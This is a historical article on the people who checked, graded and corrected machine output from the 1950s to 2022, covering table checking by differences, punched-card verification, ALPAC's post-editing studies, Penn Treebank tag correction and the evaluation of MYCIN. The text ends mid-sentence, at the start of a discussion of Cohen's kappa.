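# Human evaluators and correctors of machine output before conversational AI

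## Who checked and corrected machines before chatbots?

Between the 1950s and the early 2020s, machines that translated text, read handwriting, searched documents or screened online posts depended on people to supply the examples they learned from, grade the results, repair the drafts, approve or block decisions, and take over cases the machines could not settle. Conversational AI, which answers open-ended requests in ordinary language, came at the very end of this period. Some of the methods these people used are much older than the electronic computer. Makers of mathematical tables and operators of punched-card machines had already worked out how to find errors in large volumes of routine output, and where such checking fails.

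### Five roles and one letter

Writers on the subject use the names for this work loosely. *Discipline and Label* (Smart, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a critical study of data annotation, treats "annotator", "labeller" and "rater" as largely interchangeable. But the jobs differ in what a person may do to the machine's output and when. To illustrate the differences, suppose that in 2015 a tenant in Lyon writes a letter by hand, in French, to an insurer in Dublin to claim for a flooded kitchen.

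The insurer's scanner reads most of the page but cannot read the policy number, so it sends an image of that line to a clerk, who types the number in. The clerk is an *exception handler*, someone who handles cases that a system cannot decide or can decide only with low confidence. A translation program then drafts an English version, and a *corrector* edits the draft until the claims department can use it. Translators call this post-editing. Next, a program that assesses claims recommends a payment of €900. A *reviewer*, who can accept, change or reject a system's output before it takes effect, notices that the recommendation leaves out the ruined floor and raises the payment to €1,400.

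Two more people see the letter after the insurer has paid. A *rater* grades a system's output without changing it. She compares the program's first English draft with the French and gives it three out of five. A *labeller* assigns categories or answers to data used to train or test a system. He files the letter under "water damage", and the next version of the insurer's sorting program will be trained on that label and thousands of others.

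One person may do several of these jobs in an afternoon, but it helps to keep them apart when weighing evidence, because mistakes in each have different effects. If the reviewer is careless, the tenant gets the wrong sum that week. A careless rater does the tenant no harm but spoils a measurement that the insurer may rely on when deciding whether to buy the program. The labeller's mistake may show up a year later, in the handling of letters he never saw.

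### Why somebody has to supply the answers

The label "water damage" becomes part of a *gold standard*, the set of human answers that developers treat as correct when they train or score a system. In supervised learning, a program produces an answer for each example, compares it with the gold answer, and adjusts its internal numbers to reduce the mismatch. Scoring also requires gold answers, since accuracy is the share of test items on which the program's answer matches the gold answer. Sometimes events provide the answer, as when a lender eventually learns which borrowers repaid. But a person has to judge whether a letter concerns water damage or whether a translation reads well.

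Smart and colleagues describe "ground truth", another name for such answers, as a construct of human consensus. Errors in these answers can distort accuracy figures. If 50 of the gold answers in a test of 1,000 letters are wrong, a program that classified every letter correctly would score 95%, and a program that had learned the labellers' mistakes could score higher.

Basile, Cabitza and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Perspectivist Turn in Ground Truthing for Predictive Computing*, observe that developers have usually taken their gold standards from one person or a majority vote among a few, and have scarcely questioned them. They argue that a vote can fail when an item is so difficult that most voters get it wrong and outvote the real experts. Two people may also disagree about an ambiguous item without either being wrong. The milder remedy they propose is to collect many judgements on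 each item before reducing them to one label, and the stronger one is to keep all the judgements through training and testing. The value of further opinions depends on why the first might be wrong, a problem that the makers of mathematical tables met early.

### The Mathematical Tables Project

Before electronic computers, engineers, astronomers and navigators looked up logarithms, sines and exponentials in printed tables, and "computer" was the job title of a person who calculated them. Having two computers do the same calculation separately was a familiar way to catch errors. Swade, in *Automatic Computation*, recounts how Charles Babbage and John Herschel were comparing two such sets of results for astronomical tables in 1821. The discrepancies dismayed Babbage, who said he wished steam could do the calculations and soon began to design his first calculating engine. Swade also gives a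 reason for caution about the period's complaints of bad tables. Dionysius Lardner, who promoted Babbage's engines, counted more than 3,700 acknowledged errors in 40 volumes, but he had developed the theme for popular lectures and did not account for the errors gradually removed over decades of use.

The best-documented case of organised checking came a century later. In 1938 the Works Progress Administration, a New Deal agency that created jobs for the unemployed, opened the Mathematical Tables Project in New York. *Prehistory*, a short history by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), says the project had about 450 staff at its peak, which made it the largest computing organisation in the world. Gertrude Blanch, who had a doctorate in mathematics but could not find a job that used it, led the planning committee.

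The committee broke each calculation into worksheets that largely unskilled workers could fill in. Most only added, fewer subtracted, fewer still multiplied by a single digit, and one or two did all the division. Because the workers did not understand negative numbers, the Project gave them black and red pencils and posted the rules on the wall: black and black made black, red and red made red, and a sheet that mixed the colours went to another group. The project leaders kept the few adding machines and used them to compute starting values and verify results. *The Mathematical Tables Project*, a history note from the US National Security Agency, adds that one group computed and another checked for errors.

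According to the historian David Alan Grier's *Mathematics for the Unemployed*, Blanch soon found that computing every number twice or even three times was not enough, because different people using the same technique on the same calculation are likely to make the same mistakes. She had the computers test the tables by *differences* instead. They subtracted each entry from the next one, then subtracted neighbouring results from each other, and so on. If the entries come from a polynomial, the differences eventually become constant, and a wrong entry shows up as a jump.

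The cubes of 1 to 9 make a small example. Their third differences all equal 6, so their fourth differences should all equal 0. Suppose someone has copied the cube of 5 as 152 instead of 125. In the table below, each difference is in the row of the first entry it uses.

| Number | Entry | First difference | Second difference | Third difference | Fourth difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 12 | 6 | 27 |
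| 2 | 8 | 19 | 18 | 33 | −108 |
| 3 | 27 | 37 | 51 | −75 | 162 |
| 4 | 64 | 88 | −24 | 87 | −108 |
| 5 | 152 | 64 | 63 | −21 | 27 |
| 6 | 216 | 127 | 42 | 6 | |
| 7 | 343 | 169 | 48 | | |
| 8 | 512 | 217 | | | |
| 9 | 729 | | | | |

The one error has changed all five fourth differences in the proportions 1, −4, 6, −4, 1, the pattern left by a single wrong entry. The largest difference, 162, comes from the five entries centred on the cube of 5, so that entry is wrong. Dividing 162 by 6 gives the error, 27, and subtracting 27 from 152 gives the correct value, 125. A checker can find and correct the error this way without knowing how to compute a cube.

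The Project used the same pattern on its 1939 table of the exponential function eˣ. Roegel (2017), in *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's tables of the exponential function*, sets out the procedure from the introduction to the original volume. The computers took five neighbouring entries, a step h apart, and worked out

eˣ − 4eˣ⁺ʰ + 6eˣ⁺²ʰ − 4eˣ⁺³ʰ + eˣ⁺⁴ʰ.

This expression equals eˣ(eʰ − 1)⁴, which for a small step is very close to h⁴eˣ, so the staff accepted a result only if it was within 2h⁵eˣ of that value. A "curvature test" checked three neighbouring entries in a similar way. The computers also added the entries of the final manuscript in groups of ten and compared each total with a value they had calculated beforehand from a formula. Because this test used the manuscript itself, it could catch a number that someone had calculated correctly but copied wrongly.

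The checks seem to have worked. Roegel examined a number of values in the exponential tables and could not find an error. *A reconstruction of the Mathematical Tables Project's table of natural logarithms (1941)* (Roegel, 2017) reports that, for the Project's later logarithm tables, the staff compared most of their values above 10,000 with Thompson's table of decimal logarithms, after converting one kind of logarithm into the other, and found no error in either. They did find thirteen faulty values, most or all of them misprints, in the 1778 table by Isaac Wolfram from which they had started. Such thoroughness is harder to expect elsewhere, because the Project existed partly to keep its computers busy and could easily take on another round of checking.

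### Typing every card twice

Businesses and government offices that kept their records on punched cards had the data typed twice and used a machine to compare the two versions. They could not check them by differences, because names, account numbers and hours worked follow no smooth curve. A keypunch operator typed the contents of a paper form, and the keypunch recorded each character as holes in one of the card's 80 columns. A second operator then typed everything again from the same form on a verifier, such as the IBM 056, which compared each keystroke with the holes in the card. At a mismatch the machine stopped, and she checked the form to see which version was wrong. If the whole card matched, the verifier cut a notch in its right edge to show that it had passed. The later IBM 129 held the 80 characters in memory, so the operator could overwrite a wrong one on the spot.

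The principle is independent duplication, in which two people do the same work without relying on each other's result, and a disagreement shows where to look for an error. The important difference from review is that the second card operator had to produce her own answer before the comparison, whereas a reviewer starts with an answer from another person or a machine and decides whether to object.

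Having a second operator rekey each card catches nearly all random slips but does little about other errors, as some invented figures show. Suppose that each operator mistypes one character in 200, and that when both mistype the same character, they hit the same wrong key one time in ten. Both will mistype the same character once in 40,000 characters, and a matching error will get past the verifier once in 400,000. Now suppose that one character in 1,000 on the forms is a 1 written so badly that anybody would read it as a 7. Both operators type 7, the verifier finds no mismatch, and the card gets the notch that marks it as verified. Shared misreadings would then let through 400 times as many errors as matching slips. A third operator would make matching slips even rarer but would not reduce the misreadings. No number of operators would catch the error if the person who filled in the form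 had written the wrong amount.

Table makers had seen such shared errors in practice. Gaspard de Prony, who directed the great French tables of the 1790s, found many times that three or more computers working separately had returned the same wrong number. Two computers working independently on a star catalogue for the Astronomical Society got exactly the same wrong position for χ Cephei, and the man who later examined the catalogue missed the error. Francis Baily suspected a mistake and recalculated the position, but at first he got the same wrong result.

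Agreement can also come from copying. A comparison of logarithm tables for the national survey of Ireland found the same six errors in thirteen sets of tables published in London between 1633 and 1822. The compilers had evidently copied from one another, and ultimately from a table of 1628, so the thirteen sets amounted to a single source. Blanch's differences and the comparison with Thompson's table were stronger checks because they relied on separate calculations. A gold standard can have the same problem as the copied tables, since five labellers who follow one misleading instruction may agree perfectly and all be wrong.

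### From 1954 to 2022

The table makers and card operators mostly checked other people's work. With translation programs and later systems, people instead judged output that a machine had produced by its own rules or statistics, which might look right but be wrong.

| Date | Development | Human work |
|---|---|---|
| 1954 | Georgetown University and IBM demonstrate computer translation from Russian into English | Correctors edit machine drafts in later projects |
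| 1960s to 1990s | Post offices introduce machines that read addresses | Clerks deal with the addresses that the machines cannot read |
| 1966 | ALPAC, a committee advising the US government, publishes a critical report on machine translation | Its members weigh post-editing against ordinary translation |
| 1992 | The Text Retrieval Conference begins to compare search systems | Assessors judge which documents are relevant to a query |
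| 2005 | Amazon opens Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for crowd work (small online tasks, paid by the piece) | Workers label, transcribe and sort |
| 2009 | Researchers present ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures | Crowd workers confirm what the pictures show |
| 2010s | Social media companies expand their use of software to find banned posts | Reviewers decide many of the cases that the software flags |

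OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is a reasonable end point for this history. Before then, the people who graded or corrected machine output mostly did so as paid work on a defined task, such as translating a manual or reading an address, and it was usually possible to say what a correct result would be. Afterwards, a very large number of people began informally grading and correcting answers to almost any question. Research from before the release also has the advantage that it could not have been shaped to fit later arguments about chatbots. The boundary is not clean, since earlier in 2022 OpenAI had described training language models on people's rankings of the models' answers.

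## Does correcting a machine's draft save work?

A corrector who starts from a machine's draft has to read it, find its mistakes and fix them. Whether this is faster than starting from scratch depends on the draft, the task and how fast she works unaided. In an experiment with Russian translators in the 1960s, correcting saved no time on average. In another about 25 years later, linguists labelling English words took less than half as long when they corrected a machine's draft as when they started from scratch.

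### The first post-editors

According to Hutchins, in *Reflections on the History and Present State of Machine Translation*, the researchers who began work on machine translation in the early 1950s knew that their programs would translate badly, and they proposed that people edit both the input and the output. The Georgetown and IBM demonstration of 1954 used simple Russian sentences on subjects such as the price of crude oil. Demonstrations like this led sponsors to believe that good automatic translation was a few years away, and most researchers came to treat correcting the output, or post-editing, as a stopgap that would disappear as the programs improved.

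Machine drafts still left people with work to do. The main record is the National Academy of Sciences' *Language and Machines* (1966), the report of the ALPAC committee. When the Georgetown project tried to produce useful translations in 1962, after eight years of work, it had to resort to post-editing. The edited translations took slightly longer than ordinary human ones and cost more.

The US Air Force's Foreign Technology Division, at Wright-Patterson Air Force Base in Ohio, had a similar experience. Readers generally found its unedited output unsatisfactory, so the Division added post-editors who knew Russian and had the original text beside them. One sample of the raw output, on space biology, mentions "cages of different fabrics in culture". The Russian words for "cell" and "tissue" can also mean "cage" and "fabric", and an editor without the original would have had to guess the intended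 meaning.

By the summer of 1964 the Division was translating about 103,000 words of Russian each working day. Some people had begun to call its system "machine-aided translation", but the committee preferred "human-aided machine translation" because the system relied on post-editors to make up for the machine's deficiencies.

### What ALPAC counted

The National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) in April 1964 to advise the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation, which had been funding machine translation research for about a decade. John R. Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories chaired the committee. Its members included linguists, a psychologist and two former machine translation researchers who had become disillusioned with the field's progress.

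They looked for an unmet need for translation and found none. More than 500 translators had registered with the employment service in Washington, which had no requests for a full-time translator. The Joint Publications Research Service, a government agency that sent documents to specialists working part-time at home, had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in an average month.

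To compare costs, the committee imagined an agency with 50 analysts who each read 1,000 words of Russian a day, or 11 million words a year in total. It took many of its figures from the consulting firm Arthur D. Little's study of the Air Force operation.

| Method | Quality, as ALPAC judged it | Cost for 11 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Staff translators | Good | $440,000 |
| Staff translators who dictate | Good | Under $440,000 |
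| Machine draft with post-editing | Fair | $400,000 |
| Contract translators | Fair to good | $350,000 |
| Translators with machine-made glossaries | Excellent | $310,000 |
| Joint Publications Research Service | Fair | $240,000 |
| Unedited machine output | Unsatisfactory | Over $80,000 |
| Analysts who read Russian themselves | Not rated | No translation cost |

The committee offered these estimates "with diffidence". The glossary figure, for example, assumes that glossaries would halve the cost of translators' salaries, and the post-editing figure leaves out overheads.

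Translating 1,000 Russian words cost the Air Force about $23 in staff translators' time. Post-editing a machine translation of the same length cost about $11 in labour, roughly half as much, and made up 31% of the machine route's $36 total. But typing the Russian into the machine, computing and printing cost another $7.63, which used up about two-thirds of the saving. With either method, the Air Force then paid around $14 to assemble the finished pages with their figures and equations. Overall, the machine route was about 10% cheaper than using staff translators, but far more expensive than using part-time specialists who worked at home.

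Leaving the draft uncorrected looked like the cheapest course, but it passed the work on to the readers. The committee wrote the saving per 1,000 words as

S = C_H − C_M − W × N × (T_M − T_H),

where C_H and C_M are the costs of human and machine translation, W is a reader's hourly cost, N is the number of readers, and T_M and T_H are the hours a reader needs for each version. It put human translation at $21.60, machine output at $7.63 and a reader's time at $10 an hour. It also assumed, from an experiment in which people rated translations, that raw output took twice as long to read: 0.16 hours per 1,000 words instead of 0.08. The saving is then $13.97 minus 80 cents for each reader, and it vanishes at the eighteenth reader. One agency routinely printed 175 copies of a translation. If just over a tenth of the copies found a reader, it would have been cheaper to pay a translator.

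Post-editing also left readers with some difficulties. The National Academy of Sciences report describes a test by the American Institutes for Research, which gave people the same Russian documents as human translations, raw machine output and post-edited output. In physics, people who read the post-edited version were 11% slower than those who read the human translation, and their comprehension was 13% lower, compared with 29% lower for raw output. In the earth sciences, post-editing hardly helped comprehension, which was 23% lower than with human translation for the edited text and 25% lower for the raw text. The editors had evidently repaired many sentences, but judging by this test, traces of the draft remained and made the text harder to follow than a translation written from scratch.

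The report appeared in November 1966. Hutchins (1996), in *ALPAC*, holds that the report ended substantial American funding of machine translation research for about twenty years and persuaded other scientists that the field was hopeless. He adds that people can exaggerate its effect, because the Georgetown project had received no money since 1963 and groups at Wayne State University and the University of Texas carried on into the 1970s. He agrees with the committee that the translations were poor, but complains that it considered only the needs of American scientists and agencies and ignored those of commerce and industry.

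### Twenty-three translators

ALPAC also ran its own small experiment. It sent translators two excerpts from a Russian book on cybernetics, asking them to translate one (1,135 words) from scratch and post-edit a machine translation of the other (765 words). The translators timed themselves and filled in a questionnaire. Of the 23 who replied, eleven worked under contract for the Joint Publications Research Service, six were government staff translators, three worked for commercial agencies and three taught Russian at the Defense Language Institute.

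The translators averaged 8.7 words a minute both with and without a machine draft. Twelve were faster at post-editing and eleven were slower. The differences between people were large, as these speeds in words per minute show.

| Group | Translating | Post-editing |
|---|---|---|
| Four fastest translators | 16.3 | 10.4 |
| Four slowest translators | 5.3 | 8.5 |
| Four fastest post-editors | 11.5 | 11.8 |
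| Four slowest post-editors | 6.1 | 5.3 |

The committee reported that the four fastest translators lost 34% of their output when they post-edited and that the four slowest gained 37%. But it calculated the second figure as a share of their post-editing speed. Measured against their translating speed, as is usual, the four slowest gained about 60%.

The most likely reason is that post-editing involves much translating. Eight of the 23 said they almost had to translate the original to edit the machine's draft properly, and most of the fastest translators were among them. Fourteen relied on the original somewhat less, and only one seldom looked at it. A fast translator who has understood a Russian sentence can write a good English one almost at once. When she edits a draft, she still has to understand the Russian, but she also has to work out what the machine has done with it and untangle the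 syntax. A slow translator may spend much of her time looking for words, and the draft supplies many of them. Several respondents said the draft helped with technical terms.

Two translation services in Europe had begun giving translators the terms without the machine's syntax. At the West German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim, a translator underlined the words she wanted, and a computer printed a glossary of them in the order in which they occurred. The agency's trials involved only four translators, but each worked both with and without a glossary. On average they took 66% longer without one, and they made a third fewer errors with one. One of ALPAC's 23 respondents suggested much the same arrangement.

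Part of the contrast between fast and slow translators comes from how the committee sorted them. A person who happened to do well on the translation excerpt was more likely to be placed in the fastest group and then to look worse at post-editing. When the same people are sorted by post-editing speed, as in the last two rows of the table, the draft makes little difference to either group. Post-editing still narrowed the range of speeds. The fastest translator was almost five times as fast as the slowest, while the fastest post-editor was only about three times as fast as the slowest.

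Practice did not seem to affect speed much. The ten people who had post-edited before averaged 8.6 words a minute, and the others averaged 8.8. Opinions on difficulty were almost evenly divided. Eight people found post-editing harder than translation, eight found it easier, six found it about the same, and one was undecided between easier and about the same. Those who found it harder were mostly the faster translators. Most of the group called the work tedious or frustrating. They complained about contorted sentences, purely mechanical changes, and output that often gave several possible words for them to choose from.

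Their answers about money puzzled the committee. Twenty people said whether they would regularly post-edit for less than their translation rate. Eight refused, eleven agreed, and one agreed only if no ordinary translation was available. Six of the eleven would have accepted half the usual rate or less. Their hourly earnings would also have depended on how fast they post-edited compared with translating. Only one of the eleven would have earned the same per hour as before, because he would have taken half pay but post-edited twice as fast as he translated. Another would have taken a third of the usual rate although he was slightly slower at post-editing, which would have cut his hourly earnings by about two-thirds.

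The committee suggested that translators either placed little value on their time or had exaggerated how long post-editing took. A simpler possibility is that they were willing to accept a poor rate because they were short of work, since the committee had found far more translators than jobs. The question was also hypothetical, so no translator's income depended on the answer.

The experiment had only 23 people, two different excerpts and self-reported times, so it could not settle much, and the committee called its conclusions tentative. It was less careful elsewhere. An earlier NAS-NRC (National Academy of Sciences and National Research Council) draft of the report stated that post-editing "took longer than translation", which the final version changed to "as long as". The final version also quoted at length from an article by R. T. Beyer, who found that editing took him at least as long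 as translating would have and compared the machine's English to pidgin. Hutchins objects that the committee emphasised the negative side of an inconclusive study.

### Correcting the labels on words

About 25 years later, linguists at the University of Pennsylvania faced the same choice with machine-made part-of-speech tags. They were building the Penn Treebank, a collection of more than 4.5 million words of American English, each tagged with its part of speech, such as singular noun or past-tense verb. PARTS, a program Kenneth Church had developed at AT&T Bell Laboratories, could tag the words automatically but made mistakes. For instance, it tagged "up" in "buck up nervous newcomers" as a preposition, and a corrector had to change the tag to particle.

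*Building a Large Annotated Corpus of English* (Marcus, Santorini and Marcinkiewicz, 1993) describes an experiment that the project ran at the start to decide whether to use such drafts. Four people with graduate training in linguistics each tagged four texts by hand and then corrected PARTS's tags on four others. Each text had about 2,000 words. The researchers measured errors against a hand-checked benchmark.

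| Mean result | Tagging by hand | Correcting the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Time per 1,000 words | 44 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Disagreement between two people | 7.2% | 4.1% |
| People's disagreement with the benchmark | 5.4% | 4.0% |
| Unedited draft's disagreement with the benchmark, same texts | 9.6% | 7.8% |

The last row clears up a confusing passage in the printed 1993 paper. The paper gives an error rate of 4.0% for corrected text, but its closing paragraph on the experiment then gives 9.6% for PARTS and 5.4% for "the corrected version". *First Steps Towards an Annotated Database of American English*, an earlier technical report by Marcus, Santorini and Magerman (1990), has the full figures. Both 9.6% and 5.4% are for the texts that people tagged by hand, where PARTS's output served only for comparison. On the texts that people corrected, the rate fell from 7.8% to 4.0%, so the correctors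 removed about half of the disagreements with the benchmark.

These percentages also do not measure how well PARTS worked. The Treebank made some distinctions that PARTS did not, such as between particles and prepositions, and converting the tags introduced errors in about 4% of words. The correctors therefore saw many mistakes of a few predictable kinds, which are probably easier to look for than scattered ones.

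The speed advantage is large, but the design favoured correcting. Everybody tagged before they corrected, so they started correcting with 8,000 more words of practice. They had also trained for 15 hours in correcting and only six in tagging. This probably doesn't explain the whole twofold difference, and the project went on to correct over 400,000 words at about 18 minutes per 1,000. But no equally practised group continued tagging by hand, so the true ratio is unknown.

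The evidence on accuracy is weaker. PARTS did better on the texts that people corrected than on those they tagged by hand, which suggests that the corrected texts were easier. If people's error rate when tagging by hand had fallen in the same proportion as the machine's, it would have been about 4.4% on the easier texts, and the advantage of correcting would shrink from 1.4 percentage points to 0.4. However, the correction set also happened to include a text that made correcting look less accurate, because it was full of a symbol for chemical and other formulas that the labellers had no rule for tagging. Without that text, Marcus and colleagues found an average error of 3.4% for correcting.

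The lower disagreement should also be interpreted with care because the Treebank's correctors all started from the same tags, unlike the two keypunch operators who typed the same card. If each corrector left a doubtful tag alone, they would agree without having made separate judgements. The benchmark was not wholly independent of the draft either. The researchers had derived it from the tags of the Brown Corpus, an older collection of American English, and Church had trained PARTS on material from the same corpus. Some of the agreement between the corrected text and the benchmark may therefore reflect this shared source. The experiment does support the project's decision to use drafts, chiefly because they saved so much time, but the corrected tags still contained errors that later users of the Treebank inherited.

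### Finding mistakes and fixing them

It is possible to put the two experiments in the same terms. Suppose that producing one word of finished work from scratch takes a time t. With a draft, the corrector spends a time c checking each word and a time f repairing each word that is wrong, and a share p of the words are wrong. The draft saves time if

c + p × f < t.

In the Treebank experiment, tagging from scratch took about 2.6 seconds per word and correcting a draft took 1.2. By the benchmark, the draft was wrong on 7.8% of words. If each repair took as long as tagging a word from scratch, repairing every error would have taken only about 0.2 seconds per word, leaving about a second for checking. A better tagger would therefore have saved the correctors little more time, unless it was so reliable that they could stop looking at every word.

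The translation drafts of the 1960s were much worse, and their mistakes took more work to repair. Researchers at IBM counted post-editors' changes to four machine-translated articles and found between 14 and 36 per 100 words. A corrector can fix a wrong tag by changing one word's label to another from a list of 48, whereas a misplaced verb may force a translator to rewrite the sentence. Checking was also slow, because it meant comparing a difficult draft with the Russian. Skill affects the comparison mainly through t. A fast translator needs so little time to write her own sentence that the draft can save her almost none, yet she has to read the same bad English as everybody else.

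The form of the draft can matter as well as the number of errors in it. After tagging, the Treebank project marked the grammatical structure of its sentences, again by correcting a program's output. This was much slower: people could correct more than 3,000 words of tags an hour after a month, but only about 475 words of full sentence structure an hour after six weeks. The program, Donald Hindle's parser Fidditch, suited correctors partly because it offered one analysis of each sentence, so they didn't have to choose among several, as ALPAC's translators had disliked doing. It also left a phrase unattached when it could not determine where the phrase belonged. An unattached phrase is easy to see, whereas a corrector has to notice that a misplaced phrase is wrong before she can move it.

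Marcus and colleagues also found that simplifying the structures raised output by 100 to 200 words an hour. Letting people skip one distinction that they could not make consistently added another 150 to 200. The experiment compared different kinds of draft but had no group that worked without one, so it cannot show how much time the parser saved. The results do show that correction can go faster when a project requires less detail.

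A corrector can also save time by checking less carefully, and the formula does not count the errors she then misses. Post-editing speed therefore means little without a measure of the quality of the result. Experienced Treebank staff could proofread about 4,000 words an hour when somebody had already corrected the sentence structures. At that speed they caught gross errors but could not check whether they agreed with every decision about where a phrase belonged.

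### Post-editing as a job

Translation services that kept using machines after ALPAC had to organise correction as regular work. The European Commission adopted Systran, a commercial system with roots in the Georgetown project, and the Pan American Health Organization built its own programs for Spanish and English. At both institutions people edited the machine's drafts. Hutchins wrote in the mid-1990s that every commercial system still needed human revision before its output could be published, and that only readers who wanted a rough idea of a document could do without revision.

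Institutions had usually given post-editing to professional translators because it required both languages. Hutchins thinks that was a mistake. Translators did not want to spend their days revising a machine's poor prose, and the practice damaged machine translation's reputation among them. Many organisations did better by training bilingual staff specifically as post-editors. This fits ALPAC's finding that drafts help the best translators least, although Hutchins relies on the industry's experience rather than a controlled comparison.

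Other changes improved the draft before it reached the corrector. In the late 1970s Xerox began writing documents in a restricted form of English that Systran could handle more easily. Météo, a Canadian system from the mid-1970s, translated only weather forecasts. Hutchins regards workstations as the more successful development for professional translators. These gave them dictionaries, glossaries and eventually a "translation memory", which finds earlier translations of similar passages. With a workstation, the translator decides when to use the machine's suggestions and does not have to repair a whole text she would have written differently.

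Modern translation programs produce much more fluent drafts than those the Air Force had, so there is less to repair, but the remaining errors can be harder to spot. Anybody would notice "cages of different fabrics" in an article on biology. But when a fluent English sentence has lost the word "not", the corrector will catch the error only if she compares the sentence with the original. Checking every sentence this way can take much of the time that the better draft has saved.

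Clients often offer a lower rate per word for post-editing, arguing that it is quicker. A translator who accepts 60% of her usual rate has to work two-thirds faster to earn the same per hour. The Air Force's figures suggest that this was possible, since 28 post-editors could handle about 100,000 words a day, or about 3,600 each, while a staff translator managed about 2,000. But only two of ALPAC's 23 translators gained that much speed from the draft, and both were slower than average at translating.

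## How did people grade machine output, and did they agree?

Comparing people with machines requires measuring the quality of their work as well as its speed. Nobody can look up the one correct translation of a paragraph, the right drug for an infection that no laboratory has identified, or the ideal list of documents on a subject. Researchers therefore asked people to grade the output, and then had to find out how much the grades depended on who gave them. Raters often disagreed about individual items, but their combined grades could still show which of two systems was better if the difference in quality was large enough.

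### Carroll's two scales

John B. Carroll, the psychologist on the ALPAC committee, wanted a standard test of translation quality that anybody could apply. The National Academy of Sciences printed his experiment as an appendix to the committee's report. He separated two qualities that can occur independently: intelligibility, or how easily a reader can understand the translation, and fidelity, or how well it keeps the meaning of the original.

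To grade intelligibility, raters read only the English sentence and graded it from 1 to 9, using a written description of each grade. A sentence graded 9 read like ordinary text. The general idea of a 5 was clear only after considerable study, and a 1 could not be understood however long the rater studied it. Carroll had spaced the grades so that the step from 3 to 4 would look as large to a reader as the step from 7 to 8. Without equal steps, an average grade would be hard to interpret.

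Fidelity is harder to grade, because a rater who already knows what a sentence should mean can easily read that meaning into it. Carroll therefore had the rater read the English translation first, then look at the original and grade, from 0 to 9, how informative it was compared with what she had already understood. A high grade meant low fidelity. She gave a 9 if the original reversed the meaning she had taken from the translation and a 1 if she learned nothing new from it. A 0 was for cases where the translator had added something that the original lacked.

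The test sentences came from a Russian book called *Machine and Thought*. Carroll had six English translations of it, three by people and three by machines. He picked 144 sentences at random from four passages and arranged them in six sets. Each set contained every sentence once, in a different translation from the other sets, so no rater saw two versions of the same sentence. The raters knew that machines had produced some of the translations, but not which ones.

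Eighteen of the raters were Harvard undergraduates who knew no Russian, so they graded fidelity against a carefully prepared English translation instead of the original. The other eighteen could read scientific Russian. All 36 had an hour's training and then graded their 144 sentences in three 90-minute sessions, timing themselves with stopwatches.

The students gave the three human translations average intelligibility grades of 8.30, 8.21 and 7.36, and the three machine translations 5.72, 5.50 and 4.73. Each average combines 432 grades, because three students graded every sentence in every translation. A published translation scored highest, but the difference between it and a quickly dictated one was not statistically significant. A few machine-translated sentences got better grades than some of the human-translated ones.

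The fidelity grades put the translations in almost exactly the same order. This is understandable, because the programs of the 1960s tended to wreck grammar and meaning together. But a fluent sentence with a missing "not" would get a 9 for intelligibility and also a 9, the worst grade, for fidelity. Ellen Voorhees of NIST, who spent decades evaluating search systems, notes in her lecture slides *What Gets Measured Gets Done* that earlier evaluations used fluency as a stand-in for quality and that this is no longer appropriate for recent language programs.

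Knowing Russian did not make people better raters in this experiment. Those who knew it took longer, gave slightly higher grades for intelligibility, and separated the six translations a little less clearly than the students did. Carroll thought their Russian made them work harder at understanding the English. He trusted the students more, who were closer to the people who would use translations.

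Carroll recommended using at least three or four raters, because individual leanings partly cancel out when ratings are averaged. If raters' errors are independent, the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of raters, so four raters halve it and halving it again takes sixteen. Carroll found that raters differed only modestly while sentences differed a lot, which suggests that after the first few raters it is better to add sentences. All eighteen students relied on the prepared English translation, so extra raters would not have caught a mistake in it.

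### A computer among ten prescribers

MYCIN, a program developed at Stanford University in the 1970s, recommended antibiotics for serious infections. It applied rules drawn from specialists' judgement, often before a laboratory had identified the bacteria. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter by its developers, explains why they couldn't grade its advice by what happened next. A patient may die despite the best treatment or recover despite the wrong one. The laboratory may also find a rare organism that no sensible doctor would have expected. The developers decided to count MYCIN's advice as correct if it agreed with the experts' advice, even if both turned out to be wrong.

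In the first study, five Stanford specialists reviewed the program's advice on 15 patients with blood infections and approved of just under 75% of it. The second study used ten specialists, half of them from other institutions, and again found about 75% approval. The developers were disappointed because they had wanted at least 90% before doctors used the program. But they didn't know how a human specialist would have scored. The evaluators also knew they were judging a computer, and some seemed to hold it to a stricter standard. One objected that a computer could not properly sense how sick the patient was.

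The third study dealt with both problems. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979), a physician who did not know the program's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from hospital records. MYCIN, five Stanford faculty specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. The researchers added the treatment each patient had actually received, put all ten prescriptions for each case into one format and shuffled them. Eight meningitis experts from outside Stanford, who did not know that a computer had written any of the prescriptions, then rated each one as equivalent to their own choice, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable.

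| Prescriber | Favourable judgements, out of 80 | Cases where most experts approved, out of 10 | Cases where the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Five faculty specialists | 34 to 50 (mean 55.5%) | 3 to 5 | 0 or 1 each |
| Research fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patient | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
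| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

The last column comes closest to an objective result, but it favours doctors who prescribe a lot of drugs. The doctors who treated the patients never missed an organism, but they gave two or three drugs in eight of the ten cases. In six of those eight, one drug or none would have been enough. The experts could take this overprescribing into account in their judgements.

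Yu and colleagues concluded that MYCIN compared favourably with the Stanford specialists. That seems fair for these ten cases, but the program led the best specialist by only two judgements out of 80, and another ten patients could easily have reversed the order. The developers later scored the eight experts the same way, by finding a prescription that matched each expert's own choice and counting how many of the other seven had approved it. The experts averaged about 70%, and half did better than any of the ten prescribers, including MYCIN.

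### How much agreement is luck?

When two experts judged the same prescription, they agreed on whether it was acceptable only 59.1% of the time. The disagreement was spread fairly evenly over the cases and prescribers, and was not due to some experts being generally stricter than others. In 15 of the 800 judgements, an expert rejected a treatment identical to his own, and in 22 an expert judged identical treatments differently. These inconsistencies probably arose because the form also listed doses, which the experts were supposed to ignore.

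Two people who tossed coins would agree half the time, so 59.1% is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa is a common way to allow for this:

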